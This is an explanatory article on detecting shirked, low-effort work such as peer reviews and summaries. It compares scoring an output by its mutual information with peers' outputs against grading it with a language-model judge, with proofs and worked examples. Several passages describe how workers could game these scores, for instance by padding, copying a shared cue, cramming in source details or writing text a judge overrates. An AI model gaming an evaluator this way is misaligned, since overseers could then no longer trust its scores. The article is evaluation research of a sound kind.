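# Detecting shirked work: scoring an output against peer outputs compared with asking a language model to grade it

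## Shirked work and the two ways of scoring it

Shirked work is output produced with less effort than the task called for, whether or not it looks complete. The worker may be a person, such as a journal referee or a student commenting on a classmate's project, or an AI system summarizing a document. Readers used to be able to recognize shirked work because it was short, off-topic or badly written. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models, programs that produce fluent text by predicting which words come next, have removed those signs. Two automatic methods are meant to detect shirked work without them. In direct grading, a language model, called the judge, rates the quality of the work. An elicitation score measures how much the work reveals about what another worker produced on the same task.

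### Three reviews of one paper

Most of the research uses academic peer review as its test case, partly because one large machine-learning conference, ICLR, publishes its reviews. Lu and colleagues reprint part of one from 2020. The paper under review proposed a way to initialize a neural network so that it learns symmetric functions (functions whose value stays the same when the inputs change order). The reviewer leaned towards rejection, writing that a textbook exercise already shows how to learn such functions and that it was hard to see how the idea would help on problems where we know less in advance.

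Suppose that paper gets two more reviews. One reviewer read only the abstract, and their review restates the topic, calls the theory interesting and asks for larger experiments. The other mentions the topic once and fills the rest with praise that would suit any submission, such as that the writing is clear, the subject is timely and the community is likely to be interested. All three reviews have the right headings and a sensible tone.

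A language model judge grades the quality of an output. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade reviews on understanding, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness. The careful review should do well on these criteria, but the abstract-only review has a decent chance too, because nothing in it is wrong and it has something under every heading.

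A peer comparison needs a fourth text, a review of the same paper by somebody else. Suppose this fourth reviewer also complains that the result was already known. That complaint won't surprise anyone who has read the careful review. A reader of the abstract-only review could guess that the fourth review mentions initialization and symmetric functions, but little else. The padded review is nearly useless for guessing, since its praise would apply equally well to a paper on robot grippers.

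Scoring a review against other reviews is attractive because nobody has to decide whether a complaint is justified. However, a careful reviewer who is the only one to spot a problem gets no credit for spotting it.

### What counts as shirking

*Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) gives the clearest definition of shirked work, in an economic model of journal refereeing. Each reviewer who accepts an invitation either reads and evaluates the paper or submits an AI-generated report. A real report has an appearance of 1, and a shirked report has an appearance of γ, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the AI's capability. The real report reflects the paper's quality plus some noise, while the shirked report is only noise. As γ approaches 1, the two reports become indistinguishable on the surface, but the shirked one still contains no information about the paper's quality.

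The model also gives a reason to expect more shirking as AI improves. People who would once have declined the invitation start to accept and shirk when γ passes a threshold, equal to the net cost of accepting divided by the reward for handing in something presentable. With a cost of 2 and a reward of 5, an AI report needs to look only 40 percent as good as a real one. Past that point the journal receives more reports and less evaluation. (This is theory: Hakobyan derives the jump from assumptions about costs and does not measure it.)

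Lu and colleagues use three levels of effort (high, low and none) rather than the coarser division into work and shirking. The three reviews above roughly correspond to these levels.

Under either definition, effort describes how a text was produced. A score based only on the finished text can measure effort indirectly at best, and three things besides shirking can cause the same defects.

Inability is the hardest to separate from shirking. Lu and colleagues used reviews by humans, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 to represent descending levels of effort, and treated a low score as a sign of low effort. Xu and colleagues (2024) used a closely related score to rank language models by their *ability* to review papers. Both uses are reasonable, but any shortfall in GPT-3.5's reviews presumably reflected less ability rather than less effort. A low score shows that the text carried little information,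 but not whether the worker could have done better. Determining that would require evidence from outside the text, such as the same worker's record on similar tasks or a log of which pages they opened.

Honest error differs from shirking, because a reviewer can spend a whole day on a paper and still misread an equation. *ReviewScore* (2025) addresses such misinformed reviews by having language models grade them on a five-point scale against a body of background knowledge. The grading depends on that background knowledge. A peer comparison can penalize a mistake only where the peer got the point right, and if two reviewers misread the equation in the same way, their reviews will help to predict each other. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) states explicitly that its score measures information shared with peers, not correctness.

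Outputs can also be deliberately false. Robertson and Koyejo told copies of one model to summarize news articles faithfully, lazily, or with the facts subtly changed. They scored the summaries with TVD-MI, an elicitation score that comes from asking a model whether two outputs share a source, and with a judge that had access to the article.

| Kind of summary | TVD-MI | Judge with the article | Judge without the article |
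|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.702 | 0.876 | 0.832 |
| Low effort | 0.386 | 0.355 | 0.370 |
| Altered facts | 0.371 | 0.324 | 0.672 |

TVD-MI and the judge with the article both score the bad summaries far below the faithful ones, but neither separates the lazy summary from the falsified one by a useful margin. The judge without the article rates the falsified summary nearly twice as high as the lazy one. A low score is therefore a reason to look more closely at a piece of work, but it does not establish that somebody shirked.

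Experiments do not always keep these categories apart either. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "less informative" reports, which save effort, from "untruthful" ones, which try to game the score. Yet one of its tests for low effort reverses a review's verdict, which saves no effort. Robertson and Koyejo's low-effort translations include some that the model was told to make sarcastic. A paper's claim that a method catches low effort is therefore worth checking against the texts it counted as low-effort.

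### The forms of direct grading

In the simplest form, the judge reads one output and grades it with a number, usually using a rubric such as GPT-4o's four criteria above. The main alternative is a pairwise choice. Robertson and Koyejo used a widely copied prompt in which the judge reads two responses, considers their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and answers A, B or tie. A single comparison is a poor measure of either response, so they compared each response with all the others on the same item and used its average win rate as its score.

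Either form can come with or without the source, the material the worker was supposed to use. A judge that sees the source is a source-informed judge. Without the paper, a judge cannot tell that the abstract-only review skipped the proofs. It can assess only whether the review sounds as if the reviewer had read them.

The judge may also get a reference, which is another output on the same task, to compare with the candidate. Xu and colleagues give the judge a reference in their 2026 study, which makes the comparison between judges and elicitation scores more even.

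Robertson and Koyejo use "reference" in two senses. One of their judges, labelled "ref", receives the source document, but "Human Reference" in the same paper has the ordinary meaning of a summary or review written by a person. A reader who takes "judge with reference" at face value will conclude that the judge had a model answer to compare with, when it actually had the original document. The difference matters because a judge can check facts against the source, whereas a model answer mostly lets it check whether the output matches.

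Some evaluators also show the judge what the other workers wrote. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) has judges rate the same answer twice, once without seeing peer answers and once with them, and fits a separate term for how much each judge's ratings change. A change shows that the judge reacted to the peer answers, but not necessarily that it sided with them. This is still direct grading, because the judge is still rating how good the answer is.

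### The elicitation score and its origin

An elicitation score instead measures how much easier it is to predict another worker's output after reading the one being scored. It is based on mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. This is appealing for catching shirkers because, in theory, rewriting a text without going back to the task cannot raise its mutual information with another worker's output.

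The idea began in 2005, when Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction as a way to pay people for honest feedback that nobody can check. If a participant reports that a product is "good", the mechanism turns that report into a forecast of what another participant will report, perhaps a 70 percent chance of "good", and pays the first participant according to how accurate the forecast is. If everyone else makes an effort and reports honestly, the remaining participant can expect to earn the most by reporting honestly too.

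But the organizer had to know beforehand how people's opinions were correlated. Later researchers got around this by collecting reports on many similar tasks, or by asking participants to predict each other's answers. Both fixes work for multiple-choice answers and numerical ratings, but not for a page of prose, because there are far too many possible pages.

Lu and colleagues extended peer scoring to free text in 2024. A language model assigns a probability to any passage given any other passage, so it can supply the forecast that earlier organizers lacked. Lu and colleagues call it somewhat paradoxical that the more complicated reports became easier to handle.

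Their mechanism, GPPM, rewards a report according to the probability the model assigns to the peer's report after reading the first one. That is enough for setting incentives. Xu and colleagues wanted to measure quality, so their score, GEM, subtracts how probable the peer's report was to begin with. Without the subtraction, an easily predicted peer report, such as a bland four-line review, would raise the score of any work compared with it.

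More recently, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applied the method to training language models. Each model's answer earns points for making the other models' answers more predictable, and those points are used for both evaluation and training.

These scores depend on the text an output is compared with, which can be a peer reference (another worker's ordinary output, including its gaps and mistakes) or a gold reference (an output that people accept as correct). Peer references make the method interesting, because someone with a gold answer to every task would seldom need to hire the workers. But much of the evidence comes from gold references, which are used in five of the seven datasets in the 2026 comparison by Xu and colleagues. The other two use peer references. A good result on the five shows that the score works when the comparison text is reliable, but it is an open question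 how well it works when that text is another worker's flawed output.

### Reading the numbers

Three statistics recur in this literature.

Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). If an instructor ranks four reviews 1, 2, 3, 4 and an automatic score ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, the correlation is 0.8. Researchers use it to check an automatic score against human grades. These grades measure quality, so a high correlation is only indirect evidence that the score tracks effort.

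The standardized mean difference, or Cohen's d, is the gap between two average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation. If reviews average 60 before someone deletes half their sentences and 55 afterwards, with a standard deviation of 10, then d is −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation lets us compare scores that use different scales. d should be negative after a change that removes content, and it should not be positive after a change that only adds padding.

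AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Suppose two careful reviews score 9 and 6, and two shirked ones score 7 and 3. The careful review scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC reliably below that means the score tends to rank bad cases above good ones.

For catching an individual shirker, AUC is usually more informative than d. A d of 0.5 can be highly statistically significant in a sample of a few hundred reviews, yet if both groups follow bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.64. The two figures can diverge much more when researchers average scores before comparing them. On summaries of Reddit posts, Robertson and Koyejo report a d of 7.23 for TVD-MI, which suggests near-perfect separation, but an AUC of only 0.77. They calculated d from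 scores averaged over many pairings of workers, and AUC from one pairing at a time. The AUC is therefore more relevant to an editor who has one suspicious review and one peer review to compare it with.

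## Why shared information should expose low effort, and what the proofs assume

An elicitation score can catch shirkers only if shirked text shares less information with a peer's text than careful work does. This is a theorem for some kinds of shirking, but the theorem concerns an idealized quantity that nobody can compute for real prose, and it holds only under conditions that a determined or merely lazy worker can break.

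### How to measure shared information

The candidate writes a report X and the peer writes a report Y. Each possible pair of reports has a probability P(x,y). If the reports were independent, P(x,y) would equal P(x)P(y), the probability of the first report times the probability of the second. The further the actual probabilities are from these products, the more a reader can learn about one report from the other.

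The usual measure is Shannon mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) log ( P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y)) )

The sum runs over all pairs. The answer comes out in bits if the logarithm has base 2, and in nats if it is the natural logarithm. The log term for a single pair is called pointwise mutual information, and it has an equivalent form that is easier to read:

log P(y | x) − log P(y)

This is how much more predictable the peer's report becomes once we have read the candidate's. GEM estimates this quantity. The quantity can be negative for a single pair, when reading the candidate's report makes the peer's less predictable, but its average over all pairs cannot be negative.

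Shannon's formula belongs to a larger family. Write r for the ratio P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y)), pick any convex function f with f(1) = 0, and average f(r) over pairs drawn as if the two reports were unrelated:

I_f(X;Y) = Σ P(x)P(y) f(r)

Choosing f(t) = t log t gives back Shannon information. Choosing f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives total-variation information, the quantity behind TVD-MI:

TV(X;Y) = ½ Σ |P(x,y) − P(x)P(y)|

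(Some papers leave out the ½, which doubles every figure.)

Total-variation information never exceeds 1 and can be understood as a guessing game. A critic sees two reviews and has to say whether they are of the same paper or different papers. The critic's score is the share of same-paper pairs it gets right, plus the share of different-paper pairs it gets right, minus 1. The best possible critic scores exactly TV(X;Y), so, as Robertson and Koyejo point out, a real critic's score is a lower bound on the true information.

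### A worked example

Suppose a paper is equally likely to be good or bad, and a review is one word, "accept" or "reject". Two honest reviewers each judge the paper correctly 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right 64 percent of the time and both wrong 4 percent, so they agree on 68 percent of papers.

Each reviewer says "accept" half the time overall, so if their verdicts were unrelated, each of the four possible pairs would have probability 0.25. With honest reviewers, each agreeing pair has probability 0.34 and each disagreeing pair has probability 0.16. Each of these four probabilities differs from 0.25 by 0.09, and half the sum of the differences is 0.18. The guessing game gives the same number. A critic who answers "same paper" whenever the verdicts match is right on 68 percent of same-paper pairs and 50 percent of different-paper pairs, and 0.68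 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.18.

The same arithmetic works for reviewers who behave in other ways.

| Behaviour | Agreement | Total-variation information | Shannon information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 68% | 0.18 | 0.096 |
| One answers at random half the time | 59% | 0.09 | 0.024 |
| One always says "accept" | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| One swaps "accept" and "reject" | 32% | 0.18 | 0.096 |
| Both copy the same 50/50 cue from the abstract | 100% | 0.5 | 1 |

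The first three rows come out as hoped. The half-random reviewer loses half of the total-variation information and about three quarters of the Shannon information. The reviewer who always accepts still agrees with the peer on half the papers, so a scheme that counted agreements would reward that reviewer. Scoring by mutual information would not, because a constant answer agrees with the peer no more often than chance.

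The last two rows are a problem, and both come up again below.

These figures are averages, and individual scores can be very different. The pointwise score is +0.44 bits when the honest reviewers agree and −0.64 bits when they disagree, which happens on 32 percent of papers. Even an evaluator who knew every probability exactly would therefore give nearly a third of the honest reviews a negative score, so a single comparison with one peer would be poor grounds for accusing a reviewer of low effort.

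### Why reworking a report cannot add information

If a worker turns X into X′ with no new access to the task or to the peer's report, then, by a theorem called the data-processing inequality,

I_f(X′;Y) ≤ I_f(X;Y)

For total variation the proof is short. Let M(x′ | x) be the chance that the rewriting turns report x into report x′. Because the rewriter cannot see Y, this chance doesn't depend on Y, so (with the sums running over x)

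P(x′,y) = Σ M(x′ | x) P(x,y)

P(x′)P(y) = Σ M(x′ | x) P(x)P(y)

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the new gap between joint probability and product is a weighted sum of the old gaps. Some old gaps are positive and some are negative, and they partly cancel wherever the rewriting blends two reports. The absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values, and for each original x the weights M(x′ | x) add up to 1, so the total absolute gap can't grow. For the half-random reviewer in the table, random answers blend "accept" with "reject", so gaps of +0.09 and −0.09 partly cancel, leaving a gap of 0.045 in absolute value in each cell.

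*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves the inequality for the whole family and builds a payment rule on it. The rule pays each worker the mutual information between her report and a peer's. By the inequality, altering her honest opinion before reporting it cannot increase that information, so honesty gives her the highest expected pay, whatever the peer does. Kong and Schoenebeck concede that this is partly "wishful thinking", because a real payer sees one report from each worker and not the table of probabilities.

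The inequality implies that a shirker who deletes sentences can only lower the true score or leave it unchanged. Appending the same filler to every review doesn't change the score, because a reader could remove the filler and recover the original. A faithful rewording doesn't change it either, for the same reason.

However, proving that the true score cannot rise does not prove that it must fall. For example, deleting the best point in a review leaves the true score unchanged if no peer would have written anything related to that point. Kong and Schoenebeck prove a strict fall, but their proof requires f to be strictly convex (with no straight stretches) and the probabilities to satisfy a further condition. The total-variation function ½|t − 1| consists of two straight lines, so their proof doesn't cover it, and degraded work can tie with the original.

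The reviewer who swaps "accept" and "reject" is the clearest case of a tie. Her reviews are wrong 80 percent of the time, but anyone who knew her code could decode them, so they lose no information. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a truthful mechanism with no prior information about how reports correlate cannot reward honesty strictly more than this kind of relabelling. A language model supplies such information, because its training text shows what people mean by "reject". An elicitation score built on a language model may therefore drop when somebody reverses a review's verdict, but that drop would be due to the language model, not the data-processing inequality.

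The theorem only compares the report a worker would honestly have written with the same report after she has tampered with it, but an editor usually wants to compare two different people. For that, Xu and colleagues, in the 2024 paper on GEM, use an ordering due to the statistician David Blackwell. One worker is more informative than another in this ordering if adding noise to the first worker's reports could reproduce the second worker's, and the more informative worker gets the higher true score. Many pairs of workers can't be ordered this way. If one reviewer checked the proofs and another checked the experiments, neither review is a noisy copy of the other, and which one scores higher depends on what the peers looked at.

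### Shared cues

In the last row of the table, both reviewers skip the paper and accept it whenever the abstract claims a new record on some benchmark, so they always agree. If half of all abstracts make that claim, and the claim has nothing to do with quality, the reviewers' total-variation information is 0.5, nearly three times what the honest pair earned.

This does not contradict the theorem. These reviewers took the cue from the task itself and never formed an honest opinion to rework, and the peer changed behaviour as well.

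Xu and colleagues assume in both their 2024 and 2026 papers that the candidate's and the peer's reports are independent given the task. This excludes reviewers who copy from each other, but it may not exclude reviewers who rely on a shared cue, such as the abstract. If "the task" means only whether the paper is good, two reviewers who copy the abstract are not independent given the task. But if it means the whole paper, including the abstract, then the paper fully determines each copied verdict. Two fixed verdicts are always independent, so the assumption holds even though the scores are worthless.

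A lone copier does badly. Against an honest peer, a copier whose cue is unrelated to quality earns 0. If the cue matches the paper's quality 70 percent of the time, the copier still agrees with the honest peer on only 62 percent of papers and earns 0.12, rather than the 0.18 an honest worker would earn. The problem arises when everyone takes the same cheap shortcut. Lu and colleagues describe a 2016 result by Gao and others that workers in peer grading may all be better off in an equilibrium where everyone takes it.

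Careful reviewers might be able to protect themselves by mentioning the cue too, and Lu and colleagues assume something like this. In their model, a high-effort reviewer learns everything a low-effort reviewer learns, since a person who reads the whole paper has also read its abstract. A full report then contains the cue plus an honest verdict, and by the data-processing inequality it can't score below the cue alone. Under Shannon information, the full report scores 1.096 bits and the cue alone scores 1 bit.

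Under total variation, both are exactly 0.5. In the guessing game, two reviews with the same cue are more likely than not to come from the same paper even when their verdicts disagree, so the verdicts don't improve the best critic's guess. The problem gets worse as papers become easier to tell apart. If there are 100 equally likely papers and each review makes clear which paper it is about, total-variation information is already 0.99, so careful reading can add at most 0.01.

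The standard remedy is to condition on the cue. Instead of measuring information across all papers, the evaluator measures it separately among papers with the same cue and then averages the results. The pointwise version, with z standing for the cue, is

log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | z)

The copiers' verdicts never vary for a given value of the cue, so their information falls from 0.5 to 0. Honest reviewers keep their 0.18, whether or not they also mention the cue. GEM-S works this way, using a synopsis such as the abstract as z.

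If the cue carries some information about quality, conditioning on it lowers honest reviewers' scores too, though the loss seems acceptable. With a cue that is right 70 percent of the time, their score drops from 0.18 to about 0.15, because part of what they agreed on was already in the abstract.

More seriously, conditioning accounts only for the cues the evaluator supplies. Two reviewers who defer to a famous laboratory, or paste the paper into the same chatbot, can still write matching reviews after the evaluator conditions on the abstract.

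The evaluator can't fix this by conditioning on the whole paper. If the reports are independent given the paper, that leaves them with no shared information, and every reviewer scores 0. The same assumption means that a report is related to a peer's report only through the paper, so by the data-processing inequality it can't share more information with the peer's report than the paper itself does. Somebody who submitted a copy of the entire paper as a "review" would therefore earn the highest true score available. A full copy would be obvious, but milder versions are harder to spot. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that a worker could pack in as many details from the source as possible, useful or not, to overlap with peers. They did not test such attacks, and their proof doesn't cover them because the worker goes back to the source for material instead of reworking what she already had.

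### When the score is only an estimate

Everything so far concerns true mutual information, which obeys the data-processing inequality. In practice, the scores are a language model's estimates of mutual information, and these estimates may violate the inequality.

Xu and colleagues (in the 2026 paper) handle this with an error bound. Write S for the average score, and suppose S is always within ε of the true information, both on original reports and on every manipulated version in some class. Then

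S(manipulated) ≤ I(manipulated) + ε ≤ I(original) + ε ≤ S(original) + 2ε

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step uses the data-processing inequality. So a manipulation can raise the average score by at most 2ε, and one that destroys more than 2ε of true information must lower the average score. In the worked example, answering at random half the time destroys 0.09 of true information, so a score with an error below 0.045 would be certain to penalize it on average.

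The proofs are most vulnerable where they require the error to be small on every text, including all the manipulated ones, because a language model presumably estimates worst on strange texts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong condition and that ε may be large for such inputs, so they go on to test their scores.

Some scores need a weaker assumption, though. In the guessing game, no critic can score higher on average than the true total-variation information, whatever the texts. A score built on that game can therefore underestimate the information in a manipulated report but can't systematically overestimate it. This removes the first ε in the chain, and the remaining ε concerns only the original reports.

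Similarly, in GEM, the average log probability that a model assigns to the peer's report is highest when the model's probabilities are the true ones. If a manipulated review misleads the model, its predictions get worse on average and the score goes down. (GEM's baseline term can also be wrong, but it is the same for every candidate compared with the same peer, so it cancels.) This is why the 2024 result for GEM has a single ε. Given enough tasks, a worker who is more informative in Blackwell's sense scores no more than ε below a less informative one.

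These scores should be hard to inflate with nonsense, but because of the remaining ε they may still reward good presentation. Suppose an honest review makes a good point in a muddled paragraph, and the language model can't use that point to predict the peer's review. If somebody then tidies up the paragraph, the score goes up even though the information hasn't changed, because the estimate for the original was too low.

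### Paying for effort

Even if careful work provably scores higher, workers may not do it, because it takes effort. Kong and Schoenebeck consider a worker who either puts in the effort to study a task properly or learns nothing about it. If she studies only a fraction of her tasks and answers the rest at random, her effort falls in proportion, but her expected score is at most that same fraction of what she would get by studying them all. Studying only some tasks therefore can't beat the better of the two extremes, so she should study either all of them or none.

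Whether a worker prefers to work or shirk depends on the other workers. If her peer has learned nothing, no report she writes can share information with the peer's, so she has no reason to work. Universal shirking is therefore stable. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that each worker has a threshold above which she will do the work, set by how many of the others she expects to work and report honestly. The threshold is higher for workers who find the job more effortful.

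Lu and colleagues prove a related result for GPPM, with their three levels of effort instead of two. The result is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that if the peer works hard and reports honestly, a worker can't expect to do better than by doing the same. For GPPM, the equilibrium is approximate because the language model's predictions are approximate.

Suppose the model's predicted distribution for the peer's report is within ε of the true one, measured by the average log score lost through using the wrong probabilities. Let L be what a low-effort reviewer learns. Then the expected score for high effort and an honest report beats

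- no effort by at least I(X;Y) − ε
- low effort by at least I(X;Y | L) − ε, which is the information that high effort adds beyond L

A worker who makes a high effort and then misreports can gain at most ε.

To turn scores into pay, the organizer multiplies them by a rate α large enough for the extra pay to cover the extra effort. With costs c_h for high effort and c_l for low effort, α is the larger of

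(c_h − c_l) / I(X;Y | L)  and  c_h / I(X;Y)

Multiplying the score also multiplies the error, so the final guarantee is only that nobody can gain more than αε by deviating alone.

In the one-word example, honest reviews share 0.096 bits. If reading the paper costs the reviewer the equivalent of $2, the organizer has to pay about $21 per bit. An error of 0.01 bits then lets a reviewer gain up to 21 cents by deviating, which is too little to tempt most people. An error of 0.1 bits raises the possible gain to about $2.10, which is more than the work costs, so the guarantee becomes meaningless. The guarantee therefore depends on how large the error is relative to the information in the work, and tedious work that yields little shared information is the hardest to pay for.

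Nobody can directly check how large ε is for a full-page review, because the true distribution of reviews is unknown. A page contains far more information than one word, but the model also has to predict it word by word, and its errors add up. Lu and colleagues call their accuracy assumption strong, and it seems safest to read the result as an explanation of why GPPM might work.

The proofs also show that conditioning on a synopsis lowers the low-effort score to the no-effort score, so paraphrasing the abstract no longer earns partial credit. The guaranteed gap between high and low effort is the same with or without the synopsis. The proof assumes that the low-effort reviewer knows exactly what is in the synopsis and nothing more. A reviewer who reads the abstract and then glances at the figures knows a little more, and may keep some of the credit.

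### How much information a sample can certify

An evaluator also has to work from a limited number of reports. Robertson and Koyejo ask how much information an evaluator could certify from N pairs of reports while assuming nothing about how the reports are distributed. To certify an amount means to state a lower bound that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. Their theorem, which extends a 2020 result by McAllester and Stratos on Shannon information, puts a ceiling on that bound. For any whole number k, with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k, the certified amount is no more than

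f(M)/M + (1 − 1/M) f(0), where M = 2kN²

For total variation this simplifies to 1 − 1/M, and for Shannon information it simplifies to log M.

With 100 pairs and k = 10, M is 200,000. The ceiling for total variation is then 0.999995, practically the maximum, and the ceiling for Shannon information is 17.6 bits. Ten times as many pairs would raise the Shannon ceiling only to 24.3 bits, and reaching 100 bits would take about 250 trillion pairs.

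The argument uses the same arithmetic as the birthday problem. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 pairs of reviews and no pair occurs twice. The sample would probably look the same whether there were infinitely many possible pairs or only 200,000, suitably arranged. With 200,000 possible pairs, Shannon information can't exceed the logarithm of 200,000. The evaluator can't rule out the smaller number, so she can't certify more information than that. Total-variation information can be very close to 1 even with 200,000 possible pairs, so allowing for that case barely lowers the amount she can certify.

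Robertson and Koyejo take this as a reason to prefer total variation. Their worst-case argument is sound, but it is a poor guide to how the scores will perform on ordinary text.

The theorem assumes an evaluator who knows only how often reports repeat and can't read them. A language model can detect that two reviews make the same odd complaint about the third lemma, which is good evidence of a common source even if neither review ever appears again. The theorem also allows an adversary to choose the distribution of reports, but real reviewers don't write to make estimation difficult.

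An evaluator could in principle certify nearly the maximum, but a particular critic with a particular prompt may fall far short of it. To pick out the worst of five reviewers, an editor only needs their scores in the right order. She doesn't have to certify how much information any of them provides.

Robertson and Koyejo say that the theorem motivates their choice of measure but doesn't determine how scores behave in practice, and their data support this. They had registered a prediction that detection would get steadily worse as tasks compressed the source more, but it was best at moderate compression, where the output was about a tenth as long as the source. When they disguised summaries of Reddit posts with artificial text patterns, GPPM, which uses log probabilities, lost less of its effect size than TVD-MI did, although TVD-MI still had the higher AUC.

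Total variation is easy to certify because it cannot exceed 1. But this limit also means that two reviews can score close to 1 merely by identifying the same paper, leaving little room for a higher score if they share more than that.

### What a guarantee for a judge would need

Direct grading would have an equivalent guarantee if no reworking of a report, without new access to the task, could raise the judge's average grade.

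A judge that sees only the candidate's text can't guarantee that reworking the reports won't raise their average grade, unless its grades are useless. A reviewer could find the text that the judge grades highest and submit it for every paper. This is a crude reworking of the original reports, and it raises the average grade unless every report was already getting the top grade. An elicitation score isn't open to this trick, because the same text submitted every time can't predict peer reviews that differ from paper to paper.

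A source-informed judge is harder to game with a fixed text, which would have to suit many different papers. To guarantee honest reporting, such a judge would have to grade so that a worker, given only what she has learned about the paper, can never expect a higher grade from writing something other than her honest report. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Xu and colleagues (2026) note that proper rules already exist for forecasts whose true outcome eventually becomes known, and that Lu and others have worked on versions for text that need a ground-truth text to score against. Nothing in an ordinary grading prompt makes it proper. Robertson and Koyejo list the gaming resistance of quality-based judging as "none", and none of the proofs above establishes any.

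If the judge's grades are always within ε of a review's true quality, and manipulation never improves true quality, then the same chain of inequalities holds with quality in place of information, and manipulation can raise the judge's grade by at most 2ε. The second condition is an assumption, whereas the corresponding step for information is a theorem, but it is hardly controversial, since few people think that filler sentences improve a review.

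So the 2ε bound by itself doesn't favour either method. But a score based on the guessing game can't overrate a manipulated text on average, whereas a language model judge can. A writer who wants a good grade for little work therefore has an incentive to look for texts that the judge overrates.

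## How each score is computed

Mutual information depends on probabilities that nobody knows, so each elicitation score replaces them with something a language model can supply. GEM and the basic version of GPPM use the probability the model assigns to the peer's text, while TVD-MI and the statement-level score use the model's answers to yes-or-no questions.

The example is again the paper on initializing neural networks, with its careful, abstract-only and padded reviews. The comparison text is the fourth review, by a peer who also complains that the result was already known.

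### GPPM

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To compute GPPM, the evaluator puts the candidate's report x in the prompt and then feeds in the peer's report y as though the model were writing it. The model returns a probability for each of the peer's tokens, given the candidate's report and the peer's earlier tokens. The score is the sum of the logarithms:

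GPPM(x, y) = log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Suppose the peer's review is a single line, "The reviewer criticizes the lack of novelty". Given the careful review, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "criticizes", 0.4 to "the lack of novelty", and 1 to the remaining words. The product is 0.24, so the score is −2.06 bits.

A longer peer review tends to lower the GPPM score because more probabilities below 1 are multiplied together. Scores are therefore comparable only between candidates scored against the same peer, or after averaging over many peers.

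The procedure requires a language model's probabilities for text the model didn't write, and Xu and colleagues (2026) note that some commercial models don't provide them. Both papers by Xu and colleagues instead used an open model for this step, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Robertson and Koyejo used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which is also open.

Lu and colleagues also proposed Judgment, a version of GPPM that doesn't need token probabilities. The evaluator splits the peer's report into separate claims and has a language model rate, on a short ordered scale, how strongly the candidate's report supports each one. When Xu and colleagues rebuilt this version in 2026, they used seven possible answers, which stood for multipliers from 1/8 (the candidate's report makes the claim much less likely) through 1 (no effect) to 8. The evaluator takes the base-2 logarithm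 of each multiplier, which gives each claim a score between −3 and 3 bits, and then combines these into one score.

The scale makes the score coarse. If the careful review made the peer's complaint 16 times as likely, the score could count it as only 8 times as likely. Xu and colleagues also warn that such answers are often poorly calibrated, so a claim that the model places at "2" may not be twice as likely.

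The synopsis version, GSPPM, adds a summary of the task to the prompt:

GSPPM(x, y) = log P(y | x, synopsis)

When the prompt already includes the paper's abstract, the abstract-only review adds little information. The padded review's score rises to match the abstract-only review's score, because the abstract now helps the model predict the peer's report whichever review comes with it. The abstract-only review's score doesn't necessarily fall.

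### GEM and GEM-S

GEM starts by rewriting both reviews, a step that Lu and colleagues introduced for GPPM. A shared writing style can make one review's text more predictable from the other's even if the reviewers agree on nothing, and rewriting is meant to remove that similarity. Xu and colleagues (2024) use the following procedure for academic reviews.

1. GPT-4o turns each review into a list with one judgment per line. Every line starts with "The reviewer appreciates", "criticizes", "questions" or "suggests". The instructions are to keep lines short and to leave out the paper's topic, ideas, methods, findings and symbols.
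2. Llama 3.1 receives instructions to act as the paper's second reviewer, along with the candidate's list as the first reviewer's judgments. The evaluator feeds in the peer's list and records its log probability.
3. The evaluator repeats the second step with the words "Not Available" in place of the candidate's list.
4. The score is the log probability from step 2 minus the one from step 3.

In the one-line example, suppose that without the careful review the model gives "criticizes" a probability of 0.3 and "the lack of novelty" a probability of 0.05, for a product of 0.015. With the careful review the product was 0.24, which is 16 times as high, so the GEM score is 4 bits. Suppose the peer's list also has a second line, asking for larger experiments. The careful review never mentions experiments, and reading it lowers the probability of that line from 0.2 to 0.1. This subtracts 1 bit, so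 the total score is 3 bits. When a task has several peers, Xu and colleagues score the candidate against each one and take the average.

Leaving out the paper's topic prevents two reviews from scoring well merely because they are about the same paper, but it also removes much of what makes a review careful. The reviewer who found the textbook exercise ends up with a line like "The reviewer criticizes the lack of novelty". So does a reviewer who guessed, without reading the paper, that the novelty was limited, and both get the same credit if the peer agrees. GEM can therefore measure whether two reviewers reached similar judgments, but it scores them without much of the evidence for those judgments.

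The comparison with "Not Available" is also imperfect, because any list of judgments, even the padded review's, shows the model roughly how long and blunt a real reviewer's lines are. This may help it predict the peer's list. The instructions describe the format in both runs, which should limit the effect.

The size of the scores also depends heavily on the predicting model. Xu and colleagues had various AI systems review papers, and the reviews by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus averaged 60.9 on GEM with the 8-billion-parameter Llama but 25.8 with the 70-billion-parameter one. True mutual information would not depend on the model used to measure it. The AI reviewers ranked in nearly the same order with both Llama models (Spearman correlation 0.93), so it seems reasonable to use GEM to compare reviewers but not to read a single score as an amount of information.

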